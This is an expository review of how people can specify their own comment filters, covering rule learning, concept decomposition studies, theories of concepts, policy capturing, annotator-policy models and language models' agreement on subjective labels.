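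Keyword rules also miss many relevant posts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched for hostile exchanges about AI using terms such as "clanker" and "AI slop". A strict rule found only 30% of the 382 posts that the researchers had sampled by hand from polarised communities, and a looser rule found 41%. The missed posts often expressed conflict through images, memes or indirect references.

The creator could keep adding words. One participant in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of people who receive hateful comments about disability, said she was constantly adding new variations of an offensive phrase to her filter. Longer rules are also harder to read. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) notes that rule-based models have to cover increasingly narrow groups of cases to become complete, which makes them harder to interpret. Its system avoids this by letting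 a trained model make most of the decisions and using the user's rules only to patch the model's output.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model to write and revise rules from labelled examples, then runs only the rules. On 200 questions from bank customers, a set of 126 rules had 97.6% precision but only 61.0% recall. The same language model scored 98.0% on both when prompted directly.

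A second task, finding personal information in court decisions, helps to explain the low recall. Rules that the language model wrote in a single attempt had an F1 of 74.2% for information with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, but 7.4% for information defined by its meaning, such as the names of people and organisations. Repeated revision raised the 7.4% to 47.8% at best. Personal attacks have no regular format, so the creator's filter is closer to the rules for names than to those for dates.

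Kovács and colleagues also tested whether people could repair the rules with one-sentence comments. A rule for quantities was matching case numbers such as "1432/03" by mistake, and after a comment pointed this out, the F1 for quantities rose from 5.7% to 35.6%. The F1 for dates did not change, but the F1 for demographic details, which nobody had commented on, fell from 40.4% to 37.7%. The system has to choose between rules that match the same text, so a change to one rule may have affected the results of another. An edit made through a language model can therefore affect more than the user intended, even when the finished rules are fully readable.

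### Using rules to produce labels

*Ruler* (Evensen, Ge and Demiralp, 2020), an earlier tool, dealt with the limited coverage of rules by not using them to make the final decisions. Users create rules by marking up a text. Suppose a user reads a review that begins "This book was so great!" and labels it positive. She highlights "book" and "great", and adds "great" to a group of positive adjectives that already contains "wonderful". She then links "book" and "great" to show that they belong together. Evensen and colleagues call groups like the one for positive adjectives concepts, but they are lists of words and have no scores.

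Ruler suggests several rules based on this, ranked by how widely they apply, and the user picks those that make sense to her. It estimates how widely a rule applies by multiplying the number of words allowed in each position. Suppose one group contains the items "book" and "electronics", and another contains two positive adjectives. A rule that accepts any item with any positive adjective scores 2 × 2 = 4, while a rule that accepts only "book" with any positive adjective scores 1 × 2 = 2.

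The chosen rules then vote on the labels of many unlabelled texts. Because the rules overlap and sometimes conflict, a statistical model estimates how reliable each one is and combines their votes into probable labels. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels can use words that appear in none of the rules. For example, if most spam comments that mention "subscribe" also contain "channel", the classifier may learn to treat "channel" as a sign of spam too.

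This solves part of the coverage problem but gives up the main advantage of rules. The user can read every rule she has accepted, but the classifier makes the decisions, and her rules are only a faster way to label its training data. If she deletes a rule, the probable labels change and the classifier has to learn from them again. She can't work out in advance which texts it will then treat differently.

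Evensen and colleagues compared Ruler with Snorkel, a system in which people write labelling rules as program code. Ten data scientists spent half an hour with each system, using it to label spam in YouTube comments and opinions in Amazon reviews. The resulting classifiers performed about equally well, but a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference. Participants found Ruler easier to use but less expressive, though it could have produced 72% of the rules they wrote in code. Evensen and colleagues also intended Ruler for people who cannot program, but their participants had an average of 12 years' programming experience, so the study doesn't show how well non-programmers would do with it.

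### Trees that ask about meaning

Another solution is to keep the tree and have a language model or similar system answer its questions. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) builds trees from questions in ordinary language, each with criteria for answering yes, no or unknown. One example is an advertising policy for Chinese online shops, which bans claims that a product makes people taller unless the claim concerns the development of minors. When a model answered this as a single question for 65 listings, it flagged 42, 24 of them wrongly. Splitting the policy into one question about the claim and another about the exemption reduced the wrong flags to five, but the model then missed three of the 18 real violations.

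A reviewer can see where each remaining error arose. One listing, for a seaweed calcium supplement, was missed because the model gave a probability of 0.51 that the claim concerned minors, although the text mentioned none. The reviewer can make a case correction by changing that one answer and running the tree again. Reviewers can also spot flaws in the tree itself. In a tree for another task, two questions led to the same verdict whatever the answer, so a reviewer could delete both knowing that no decision would change.

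The weak point is the model that answers the questions. Gao and colleagues tested their method on 8,276 cases that involved applying written rules, such as whether someone has to order a tax credit claim form. A tree fitted to one model's answers was right 67.7% of the time, almost the same as asking that model for the verdict directly (68.2%). But when the same model answered the questions in a tree fitted to a different model, accuracy was only 47.9%. On one question, one model answered yes in 199 of 5,243 cases, and the other answered yes in 2,156 of the same cases. A user could not have known from reading the question which set of answers she was getting.

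## How people break down what they know

Trees, prompts and concept models all require the video creator to name the factors behind her judgment. Lam and colleagues think this suits people because concepts match "the ways that humans prefer to decompose and express their knowledge". They cite one study, in which people taught an imaginary machine. Some results from decades of psychological research on related questions suggest that people know less about the factors behind their judgments than they think.

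### What a decomposition is

Simard and colleagues define a concept as a mapping from any example to a label value. For example, one concept labels every possible comment Remove or Keep, and another labels it "insult" or "not an insult". A feature is a concept that gives each example a number, so it is the closest equivalent of a named factor in a concept model. A schema is a graph of the relationships between concepts, for example that tennis is a sport or that "tennis" and "soccer" are mutually exclusive. Decomposition means using simpler concepts to express more complex ones.

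Decomposition, like the named groups in structured labelling, is most useful when people change their minds. For example, if someone collecting web pages about gardening has made "botanical garden" a separate concept, and later decides that pages about botanical gardens don't belong, she can exclude them all by changing one relationship.

But a decomposition is never unique. The creator could describe a personal attack as

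insult AND aimed at someone in the discussion

or as

attack on me OR attack on another commenter

If "someone in the discussion" means her or another commenter, and an attack is an insult aimed at a person, the two versions give the same verdict on every comment, so no set of labels could show which one is hers. But some changes are easier to make in one version than in the other. If she decides to tolerate attacks on herself, she can delete one concept from the second version, but in the first she has to split a concept in two. If she decides that sneers are insults, she makes one change in the first version and two in the second. Simard and colleagues compare switching between such versions to refactoring, in which programmers restructure a program without changing its results.

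Simard and colleagues also doubt that people can see their own decompositions. They argue that people evaluate an example's features unconsciously when they label it, and that anyone who knew the program running in their head could give it to the computer without machine learning. People can sometimes work out parts of that program, especially if asked the right question, but this is a skill that some have more of than others. Simard and colleagues compare it to learning to program. A bright student can learn the functions of a programming language in a week or two and still have no idea how to start writing Tetris, though most could do it after 6 to 12 months. They ran no experiment to support this analogy, but they are among the strongest advocates of decomposition, and even they expect people to have to learn it.

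### Teaching a system played by researchers

Lam and colleagues cite *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching* (Ng, Suh and Ramos, 2020), which examined what kinds of knowledge people teach, how they come up with it and what they find difficult when they teach a machine to classify documents. An earlier workshop paper, *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* (Ramos, Ng and colleagues, 2019), describes how such a teaching session worked.

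Twenty people each spent 45 minutes teaching a simulated system, played by researchers, to tag documents as business, food or both. Participants labelled documents, wrote whatever they thought would help on sticky notes, and arranged the notes into a map. The researchers told them what the system had and hadn't understood, which often led them to break an idea down further. For example, participants explained "header" in terms of font size or the order of the content.

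People combined elements of labelling, rule-writing and weighted concepts. They named concepts such as meats and banks, and wrote rules, including one that labelled a document as food if certain keywords appeared more than five times. They marked evidence as strong or weak, or gave it stars. They also chose examples carefully, and many looked through the documents before labelling any. In a poster about the same research, Ramos and colleagues add that people preferred to give examples of some concepts instead of describing them.

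They also held back knowledge that would have helped. Some participants thought "money" was too general because it could apply to either topic. Leaving it out makes sense if the system needs a rule that settles the matter, but it is a mistake if the system weighs evidence. Suppose "money" appears in 60% of business documents and 20% of food documents. Seeing the word then triples the odds that a document is about business rather than food. The researchers had told participants not to worry about how the learner worked, but participants formed a theory anyway and edited their knowledge to fit it. The creator could leave out "joke" for the same reason, because jokes appear both in comments she removes and in comments she keeps.

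The main weakness of the study is that the researchers told participants they could give knowledge as "concepts, relationships and/or rules", and participants then did so. This shows that people can work in these forms, but not that they "prefer" them, as Lam and colleagues put it. To test a preference, researchers would have to leave the form open, or offer several working tools and see which one people kept using. The sessions also produced no model, so nobody could check whether the knowledge was any good. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that participants who could not build and test their concepts struggled to understand how the model worked, and so found it hard to express subtler kinds of knowledge.

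### Teaching a system to recognise a cyclist

The workshop paper also describes a parallel study with images. *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models* (Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2020) appears to report the same study in full. Twelve people at a large technology company, six of whom had never built a machine-learning model, taught an imaginary system called Pixie. Each explained one of three concepts: a person riding a bicycle, a person playing tennis or a bird's nest in use. They did this first from memory, then with pictures to label, and finally with pictures that Pixie had supposedly labelled.

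The two accounts differ on how much freedom participants had. According to the workshop paper, the researchers asked for "sub-concepts, relationships and/or rules", while in Sultanum and colleagues' version they asked for a free explanation, and people could talk, draw or gesture. If the later account is complete, the image study is better evidence of what people do without guidance. Even so, the researcher who spoke for Pixie asked scripted questions, such as what a racket is and how the court relates to the net, which encouraged people to think in parts and relationships.

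Most participants described the usual case first and added exceptions when they saw unusual pictures. A typical explanation of tennis listed objects (a racket, a net), attributes (the yellow-green ball) and relationships (the person holds the racket), and used many words like "often" and "mostly". Participants struggled to describe the ground, twigs, water or the difference between natural and man-made things, and used pictures instead. One found it easier to explain a single image than to give an explanation that Pixie would apply to everything. Another realised partway through that continuing would contradict all their earlier explanations of what counts as playing tennis.

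Sultanum and colleagues then built a working version of Pixie. Users could name a concept or link two concepts with a relationship, as in "person on top of bicycle", and add a modifier such as "sometimes". Eight new participants had 40 minutes to teach it to find people riding bicycles, and they wrote an average of six descriptions each. They rated the complexity of this at 2.5 out of 5, though three called the task surprisingly challenging.

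Participants struggled partly because they could see several decompositions and had no way to choose between them. One was thinking about "person holding handlebars", but had not yet realised that people standing next to a bicycle hold the handlebars too. Another counted a scooter with a seat as a bicycle, but not an otherwise identical scooter without one, and could not explain why. But a third felt that writing descriptions had turned a gut feeling into a clearer idea. People's criteria therefore changed as they described them, much as they do during labelling. This can be a benefit, but it means that people who list factors on a form partly create their answers as they write.

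The language also gave participants no way to tell Pixie what a cyclist is not, or what to ignore, which four of the eight wanted to do. The study does not show that descriptions improve a model, because Pixie's detectors learned only from the labels. Participants who gave the same labels got the same predictions, regardless of how good their descriptions were.

### What people have in mind when they have a concept

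A person may be able to sort scooters without being able to explain how they differ. This is easy to explain under some theories of concepts (mental categories such as "bird" or "insult") and hard under others. Each theory leads to a different expectation about what people can write down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls the oldest of these theories the classical theory. It holds that most concepts have definitions made of simpler concepts, which give necessary and sufficient conditions. The standard example is "bachelor", which applies to all unmarried men and no one else. To categorise something, a person checks whether it meets each condition. If "insult" works like this, the creator could in principle write a complete rule for it, though she might have to test many drafts against counterexamples first.

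In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that many categories are a matter of degree. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. When Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked students to list the attributes of chairs, lamps, rugs and other furniture, they found few attributes that every piece shared, and the most typical pieces had the most in common with the rest. On the prototype view, a concept is a summary of typical features, some of which count more than others. A weighted sum approximates a prototype well, so this theory suits concept models best. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* notes that, on this view, people acquire concepts by simple statistical association, with little room for reflection or active revision, so the creator could have weights in her head that she never chose or noticed.

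Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer (1978) proposed that people may not form a summary at all. They remember individual cases, called exemplars, and compare new ones with them. For each feature on which two cases differ, Medin and Schaffer multiply their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that number is 0.2, and the creator remembers three comments:

| Remembered comment | Insulting word? | Addresses a commenter? | Verdict |
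|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a moron" | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| "This bill is moronic" | Yes | No | Kept |
| "You make a good point" | No | Yes | Kept |

A new comment, "What an idiot you are", has both features. Its similarity is 1 to the first comment and 0.2 to each of the others, so the probability that she removes it is

1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71

"The senator is an idiot" has only the insulting word, and its probability is

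0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.16

She acts as if she followed the rule "insulting word AND addresses a commenter", but she has only three memories. If someone asked her for her factors, she would have to invent them.

Gregory Murphy and Medin (1985) objected that similarity alone cannot explain how people categorize things, because any two things are alike in countless ways. They argued that people's theories about the world determine which similarities matter. If a man at a party jumps into the swimming pool with his clothes on, the other guests may conclude that he is drunk. They do so because drunkenness would explain what he did, even though jumping into pools isn't on anyone's list of the features of drunk people.

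One comment is enough to separate the four theories. Someone writes under the creator's video: "Bless your heart, you really tried."

| Theory | How she decides | What she can write down |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Nobody is called stupid or worthless, so it fails her definition of an insult and she keeps it. | A complete set of conditions |
| Prototype | It has few typical features of an insult and some typical features of praise, so it is a weak case and she probably keeps it. | Typical features and rough weights |
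| Exemplars | It is very close to a comment she removed last week, so she removes it. | The old comment, but few general factors |
| Theory | She asks why a stranger would write this under a video about gun control, decides it is contempt, and removes it. From a friend who knows how long the video took, she would keep it. | An explanation of this case, and only some of the facts that would matter in others |

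She could fix the definition by changing it to "expresses contempt for someone". But she would still need all the same background knowledge to recognise contempt, so the short definition only hides the difficulty. A concept model has a similar problem when it uses a single concept called "contempt" and relies on a language model to recognise it.

Many psychologists think people use more than one of these methods, depending on the category and the task. Only the first theory predicts a complete list of factors. The others still allow for a useful list, since even a person who relies on memories can notice what the removed comments have in common.

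### Stated reasons and actual reasons

The list may also be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best one. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of what affects such choices rather than by observing their own thinking.

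People's stated reasons can still be true. No shopper would accept position as a reason for choosing a pair of stockings, and the stockings themselves gave no real reason to prefer one. But "It threatens me" is a good reason to remove a comment, and the creator is probably right when she gives it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) also argued that people report more accurately what they are attending to during a task than why they did something earlier. A tool would therefore do better to ask the creator what she notices in the comment in front of her than what matters to her in general.

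Researchers can check stated reasons by policy capturing. They ask someone to judge many cases that vary in known ways, then use regression to estimate how much each factor affected the judgments. Suppose the creator scores four comments from 0 to 10 for how much she wants them gone:

| | No joke | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| No insult | 0 | 0 |
| Insult | 8 | 7 |

An insult raises the score by 8 when there is no joke and by 7 when there is one, or 7.5 on average. A joke makes no difference when there is no insult and lowers the score by 1 when there is one, for an average change of −0.5. If she had told the researchers that jokes and insults matter about equally to her, her statement would not match the scores. Real comments don't come in such neat combinations, and factors that usually occur together can distort the estimates. This may have happened with the restaurant reviewer whose fitted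 weights conflicted with the stated ones.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind in 1971 and found that people tend to overestimate how much they use minor factors. A judge may claim to balance many factors when two or three account for most of the decisions. However, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty (1989) later found that many people could pick out their own captured policy from a set that included other people's. This is encouraging for concept models, because users can look at a fitted set of weights and judge whether it seems right, which seems to be easier than coming up with the weights themselves.

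Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) suggests that the exact weights often matter little. In one example, people predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten facts about each student. Their predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real grades. A weighted sum fitted to each person's own predictions did better, at 0.50, because it applied that person's policy consistently. A sum that gave every fact the same weight reached 0.60. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and bad at combining them. In support of concepts, Lam and colleagues cite similar findings that simple statistical rules with a few readable features substantially outperform judges, doctors and managers.

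The creator's earlier filter shows the same pattern. It gave weights of +0.6 to insults, +0.9 to threats and −0.4 to jokes, and removed comments that scored 0.5 or more. The next table compares these weights with +1, +1 and −1, and then with those second weights but no "joke" concept.

| Comment | Original weights | Equal weights | Equal weights, no "joke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish joke | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
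| Fan's joking threat | 0.24 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Stronger joking threat | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Mild insult and mild threat | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Changing all three weights changes none of the four verdicts, but omitting one factor reverses three of them. The weights would matter more for other comments, especially those near the threshold. But if she has limited time, she should probably spend it looking for missing factors.

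A weighted sum can be more consistent than the creator but not more accurate, because her own judgment is the standard for her filter. In Dawes's case, a formula could be more accurate than the judges because they were predicting grades.

### Inferring a policy from labels

Most policy-capturing studies use a few factors that the researchers choose in advance. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts with hundreds of factors. It studies annotators, the people or language models that label AI outputs as safe or unsafe for training and testing. Annotators often disagree, and developers need to know why. A misunderstood task calls for clearer instructions, an ambiguous policy calls for a clearer one, and a difference in values calls for a discussion about whose view should count.

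Oesterling and colleagues fit a small concept bottleneck model, which they call an Annotator Policy Model, to each annotator's labels. They chose not to ask annotators for their reasons, partly because of the cost and partly because of Nisbett and Wilson's findings. To get the concepts, they had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in the texts of BeaverTails, a public dataset. Merging similar items left 483 concepts. An embedding model then marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts record only what a text mentions, such as a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful. All the annotators' models therefore receive the same concepts for a given text, and should differ only in how the annotators judge them.

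The last step is either a logistic regression with no negative weights or a set of rules. Each rule lists concepts that together make a text unsafe, such as "weapon AND instructions" or "drug AND dosage", and a text is unsafe if it matches any rule. In both forms, a text is safe unless something in it counts against it. This prevents silly findings, such as that mentioning food makes a text safe, but it would not suit the creator, who lets a joke count in a comment's favour. She would need to replace "insult" with something like "serious insult".

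Five language models acted as annotators in tests of the method. Any two of them disagreed on 10 to 20% of the BeaverTails texts. The table gives the range across the five models for BeaverTails and a second dataset, WildGuardMix.

| | BeaverTails (drugs and weapons) | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weighted version | 73–82% | 74–79% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 71–83% | 76–80% |
| Share of the annotator's unsafe labels that the rules caught | 47–78% | 48–62% |

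Accuracy was above 80% for only three of the five annotators on the first dataset and none on the second, although Oesterling and colleagues summarise it as above 80%. More concerning, the bottom row shows that for some annotators the rules missed about half of what they considered unsafe, so anyone who read those rules as a full statement of the policy would be badly misled. However, the concepts came from BeaverTails and worked nearly as well on the second dataset, so they were not specific to the first.

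Two further tests checked whether the models find the right factors. In one, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe, and separately to treat drugs as safe, then fitted a model to each set of labels. The concepts that appeared only in the first model all concerned drugs, and those only in the second all concerned weapons, as they should. This is an easy test because the researchers deliberately made the two policies very different.

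In the other test, the researchers took texts that an annotator had called unsafe, had GPT-4o remove the concepts behind the fitted model's unsafe verdict with as few changes as possible, and asked the annotator to judge the texts again. In most cases, the annotator's new verdict matched the fitted model's. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because a concept that merely tends to accompany the real reason should fail this test. But many edits replaced dangerous items with harmless ones, which would change almost any annotator's mind, so the result is weaker evidence of what is particular to each annotator. Some edits only added a disclaimer that the text was fictional.

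Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to 123 people who had each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had apparently marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions did not clearly cover either case. If asked which factors they considered, a rater might well have answered "offensive language" or "bad advice" and not mentioned any of this.

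The researchers also compared groups of raters. One rule appeared in the model for Millennials but not in the one for older raters. It flagged conversations where false claims were presented as true and the chatbot was kind and changed the subject. In one such conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Perhaps it bothered the Millennials that the chatbot never corrected the user. The method excludes features that describe something missing, so "changes the subject" may be standing in for the missing correction.

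To check that such rules reflect real differences, Oesterling and colleagues measured what share of disagreements the rules explain. If one group calls 20 conversations unsafe that another calls safe, and the first group's unique rules explain 12 of them, the score is 0.6. Where scores were low, the unique rules were often another way to describe conversations that both groups had judged alike. An algorithm can also break down the same policy in more than one way, so two people with different fitted rules may have the same policy.

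Human raters have no known policy to check the rules against. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why, and suggest that future work collect annotators' explanations. Until someone does, it is hard to say whether raters would recognise these rules as their own. Few creators would label 350 comments, and with 20 or 40 labels, many more sets of rules would fit equally well.

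### What to ask the user for

People can name useful factors, but they need cases in front of them to do it well. Pixie's users revised their descriptions when they saw counterexamples, and participants in the model sketching study came up with more than half of their ideas after they started building. A blank form headed "List the factors that matter to you" comes too early if the creator hasn't looked at any cases. She would do better to judge some comments first, including hard ones, and write down what she notices as she goes.

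The form should also ask for factors that count only a little, or only in combination with others. Otherwise she may leave out "joke", as the participants left out "money". The form doesn't need to ask for precise weights, because an algorithm can estimate them from her labels and she can check whether they seem to match how she decides. When she can't put a factor into words, as with the two scooters, the form should let her attach an example.

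A user's stated factors and her labels sometimes disagree, and neither is automatically right. For example, she may say that sneers don't bother her, but remove sneers from critics and keep the same sneers from fans. A filter trained on her labels would copy this habit without her knowing, while one built from her stated factors would ignore it. She needs to see the disagreement to decide whether the filter should treat everyone alike or whether a sneer from a fan really is different.

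## Whether people and models mean the same thing by a concept

Once the video creator has settled on her factors, a model scores the comments on them. Her weight on "insult" therefore applies to what the model scores as an insult, which may differ from what she means by the word for three reasons. People disagree about what an insult is, so the word may have no single meaning for a model to learn. The model may apply the word consistently, but not in the way she does. Or it may rely on something that no ordinary word describes, so any familiar name for it is partly wrong.

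### How far people agree

After their 2023 model sketching study, Lam and colleagues checked some of the participants' most popular concepts. Four members of the research team labelled all 40 memes by hand. For text, they used "religion", "political", "racism" and "violence". For images, they first tried "racism", "nudity" and "violence", but these appeared in only 4.2% of cases on average, too few for a reliable estimate, so they switched to "muslim", "historical", "political" and "animal".

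They measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The text concepts appeared in 19.4% of the memes on average. Two raters who each said yes to a random 19.4% would agree on 0.194² + 0.806² ≈ 69% of them. The average kappa for text concepts was 0.68, or about 0.69 + 0.68 × 0.31 ≈ 90% agreement. For image concepts, it was 0.60, or about 91% agreement. Kappa was lower for image concepts despite the slightly higher raw agreement because they were rarer, which made chance agreement higher.

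Strangers would probably agree less than these four colleagues did, especially on concepts vaguer than "animal". In a later study of AI safety experts at Apple, two participants each created a concept called "bullying". One defined it as abusive content meant to make a particular person feel bad, and the other as "content that affects the user's mental health and state". A message saying that a friend has died fits the second definition but not the first. A model given only the word "bullying" can't match both people's definitions.

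### High accuracy on rare concepts

Lam and colleagues then compared the concept scores from GPT-3 (for text) and CLIP (for images) with the hand labels:

| | Text concepts | Image concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of memes with the concept | 19.4% | 13.3% |
| Agreement among raters (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

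An accuracy of 0.90 sounds good and an F1 of 0.60 does not, but both can describe the same scores. Applied to 1,000 images, the figures for image concepts give roughly these counts:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds it | 85 | 57 | 142 |
| Model does not | 48 | 810 | 858 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

The model labels 895 images correctly, but 810 of these do not show the concept. It misses 48 of the 133 images that do, and it is wrong about 57 of the 142 images where it reports the concept. F1 does not count those 810 images, so it is much lower than accuracy. For text, a model that never reported any concept would have been right about 81% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-3.

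How rare a concept is also affects how much the creator can trust a high score. Suppose only 20 of her 1,000 comments are threats, and the model catches and wrongly flags comments at the same rates as in the table. It would catch 13 threats and wrongly flag 64 other comments, so only one flag in six would be correct. The table's rates come from 2022 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but the same calculation applies to any model.

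### How well models of 2026 score subjective concepts

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 recent language models on 18 older labelling tasks, with instructions but no labelled examples. The next table gives macro-F1 for five subjective concepts. The last column is for RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and older model that earlier researchers had trained on labelled examples for each task.

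| Concept (number of categories) | Random guessing | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best of the 19 models in 2026 | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness (3) | 33.3 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| Humour (2) | 49.5 | 61.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Emotion (6) | 16.7 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Implicit hate (6) | 16.7 | 3.7 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Empathy (3) | 33.3 | 6.4 | 31.4 | 71.6 |

The models have improved since 2023, but the small trained model still beats all 19 of them, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all five concepts. Its advantage comes from learning from labels how a particular group of people used "polite" or "empathetic", rather than from understanding language better. Some of what it learned may be quirks of the dataset rather than meaning. Still, the results suggest that a capable model mostly lacks information about how these people use the word, and the creator's examples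 could supply the same kind of information about how she uses it.

She also can't rely on a model's confidence to find where its interpretation differs from hers. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that picks from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each. On the typical task, Jev was at least 90% confident on 37.6% of the items, and 81.5% of those answers matched the labels people had written. On empathy, only 38.3% of its answers at that confidence matched, barely above the base rate of 37.1%.

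Models also differ from each other, so changing the model can change what a concept means. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four language models labelled the same Bengali social media posts. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.56 for sentiment, below 0.39 for hateful content and about zero for sarcasm. Kappa can be zero even when models agree on most posts. For example, if each model marks a random 2% of posts as sarcastic, any two of them agree on 96% of posts. The models tended to fall back on default labels, so they may have agreed that most posts were not sarcastic but disagreed about which ones were. A user would want a sarcasm score to identify those posts.

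*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found too little agreement on evaluative language to rely on either people's or models' labels for training a classifier. It recommends checking a model's labels for each new task. All the human annotators were non-native English speakers, which may have lowered their agreement.

Models do better when estimating what a group thinks on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from a given group, such as women. They asked models what percentage of that group would find a comment toxic. For women, a single answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

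That is a lower standard than it sounds. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 as an estimate of that share. Averaging four women's answers reduces this to 0.06, and a model that is off by 24 percentage points does equally well. Even with a perfect estimate of 60%, the creator's filter could not determine whether she herself would find the comment toxic. Letting the models reason before answering could make their estimates worse, because they shifted from estimating how people would react towards applying a definition of toxicity.

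### Defining a concept by its cases

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets people say what they mean by a concept and see how a model interprets it. Michelle Lam, who also led the model sketching work, built it with colleagues at Apple for specialists who decide how a language model should behave. A concept in this tool has a name, a written definition and a set of example cases, whereas in model sketching it was a word or short phrase. Each case contains a user's input and the model's response.

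The tool, Policy Projector, shows cases as dots on a map and puts those with similar text close together. A user can turn a cluster of cases into a concept, or start from a name and definition. A language model then looks for other cases that fit. In the researchers' example, a policy designer selects a cluster about disputed territories, and the tool finds ten more candidates. Some concern historical conflicts, so the designer narrows the definition to ongoing ones. The designer does not realise that the definition is ambiguous until the model applies it more widely than intended.

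Concepts then become the conditions in if-then rules. One rule in the paper has the model suppress an endorsement and add the source of the advice when a response contains both medical advice and an endorsement. A rule can also block a response or attach a warning. The creator could define "insult" the same way. She would select comments she considers insulting, read the ones the model adds, and revise the definition if it includes rude remarks about a senator.

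Twelve Apple employees who worked on the safety of generative AI tested the tool. They had 400 emails and text messages written to provoke bad behaviour, with a language model's summary of each. They wrote 31 concepts of their own and 24 rules. All 12 found it easier to spot gaps in a policy with the tool than in their normal work, and 11 found it helpful for writing rules. But they were comparing the tool with their memory of their normal work, which mostly meant documents and meetings, and nobody measured whether their rules were better. Three of them were initially confused about the difference between a concept and a rule, so people without their background may well be too.

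The version of the tool that participants used could join concepts only with AND. One participant wanted a rule that would warn people about threatening messages instead of blocking the messages, because someone in danger needs to know about a threat. The participant meant it to apply to a threat combined with any one of three kinds of violence, but the tool required all three at once. The researchers later added OR and NOT.

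The researchers tested how well GPT-4o-mini applied the participants' definitions by having it search all 400 cases for ten of the concepts. It found 12.5 cases per concept on average. One researcher then labelled 30 cases for each concept, including up to 15 that the model had selected. Against these labels, the model's accuracy was 85.8%, its precision 67.2% and its recall 99.2%.

The recall figure is probably too high for the full set of cases. Its average and spread are consistent with the researcher finding only one miss among the roughly 180 rejected cases they read. The model rejected nearly 3,900 cases across the ten concepts, so one miss in 180 suggests about 20 overall. With about 84 correct finds, recall would be closer to 80%, though an estimate based on one miss is very rough. The creator would also have trouble estimating recall, because she can see false matches in the list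 the model returns but has to read the comments it left out to find the misses.

A second researcher labelled the same 300 cases. The two researchers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, and the model agreed with them only slightly less, at 0.67 and 0.73. However, neither researcher had written the concepts. The test shows that a written definition can give people and a model a similar understanding of a concept, but not that this understanding matches what the definition's author meant. To test that, the participants who wrote the concepts would have had to label the cases themselves.

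### Names for what is inside a model

In the work described so far, a person chooses a word and the model tries to apply it. Some researchers instead look for factors that a model already uses and then name them. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for exploring such factors in Gemma 2, a small language model from Google.

At each layer of the model, Gemma represents each piece of text as a list of 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely stands for one thing, since it may be high for several unrelated topics. A sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, rewrites the list in a form that is easier to interpret. If x is the original list, it calculates

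z = f(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The first line turns the 2,304 numbers into 16,384 new ones, called features. The function f typically sets negative values to zero. The second line approximately reconstructs the original list from the features. Training adjusts the weights (Wₑ and W_d) and the constants (bₑ and b_d) so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while nearly all the features are zero. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise.

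The features have no names at this stage, so another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labels each one by reading passages that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. A label is therefore a guess based on selected examples. It can be too broad if the examples leave out cases that don't activate the feature, or too narrow if things outside the selection also activate it.

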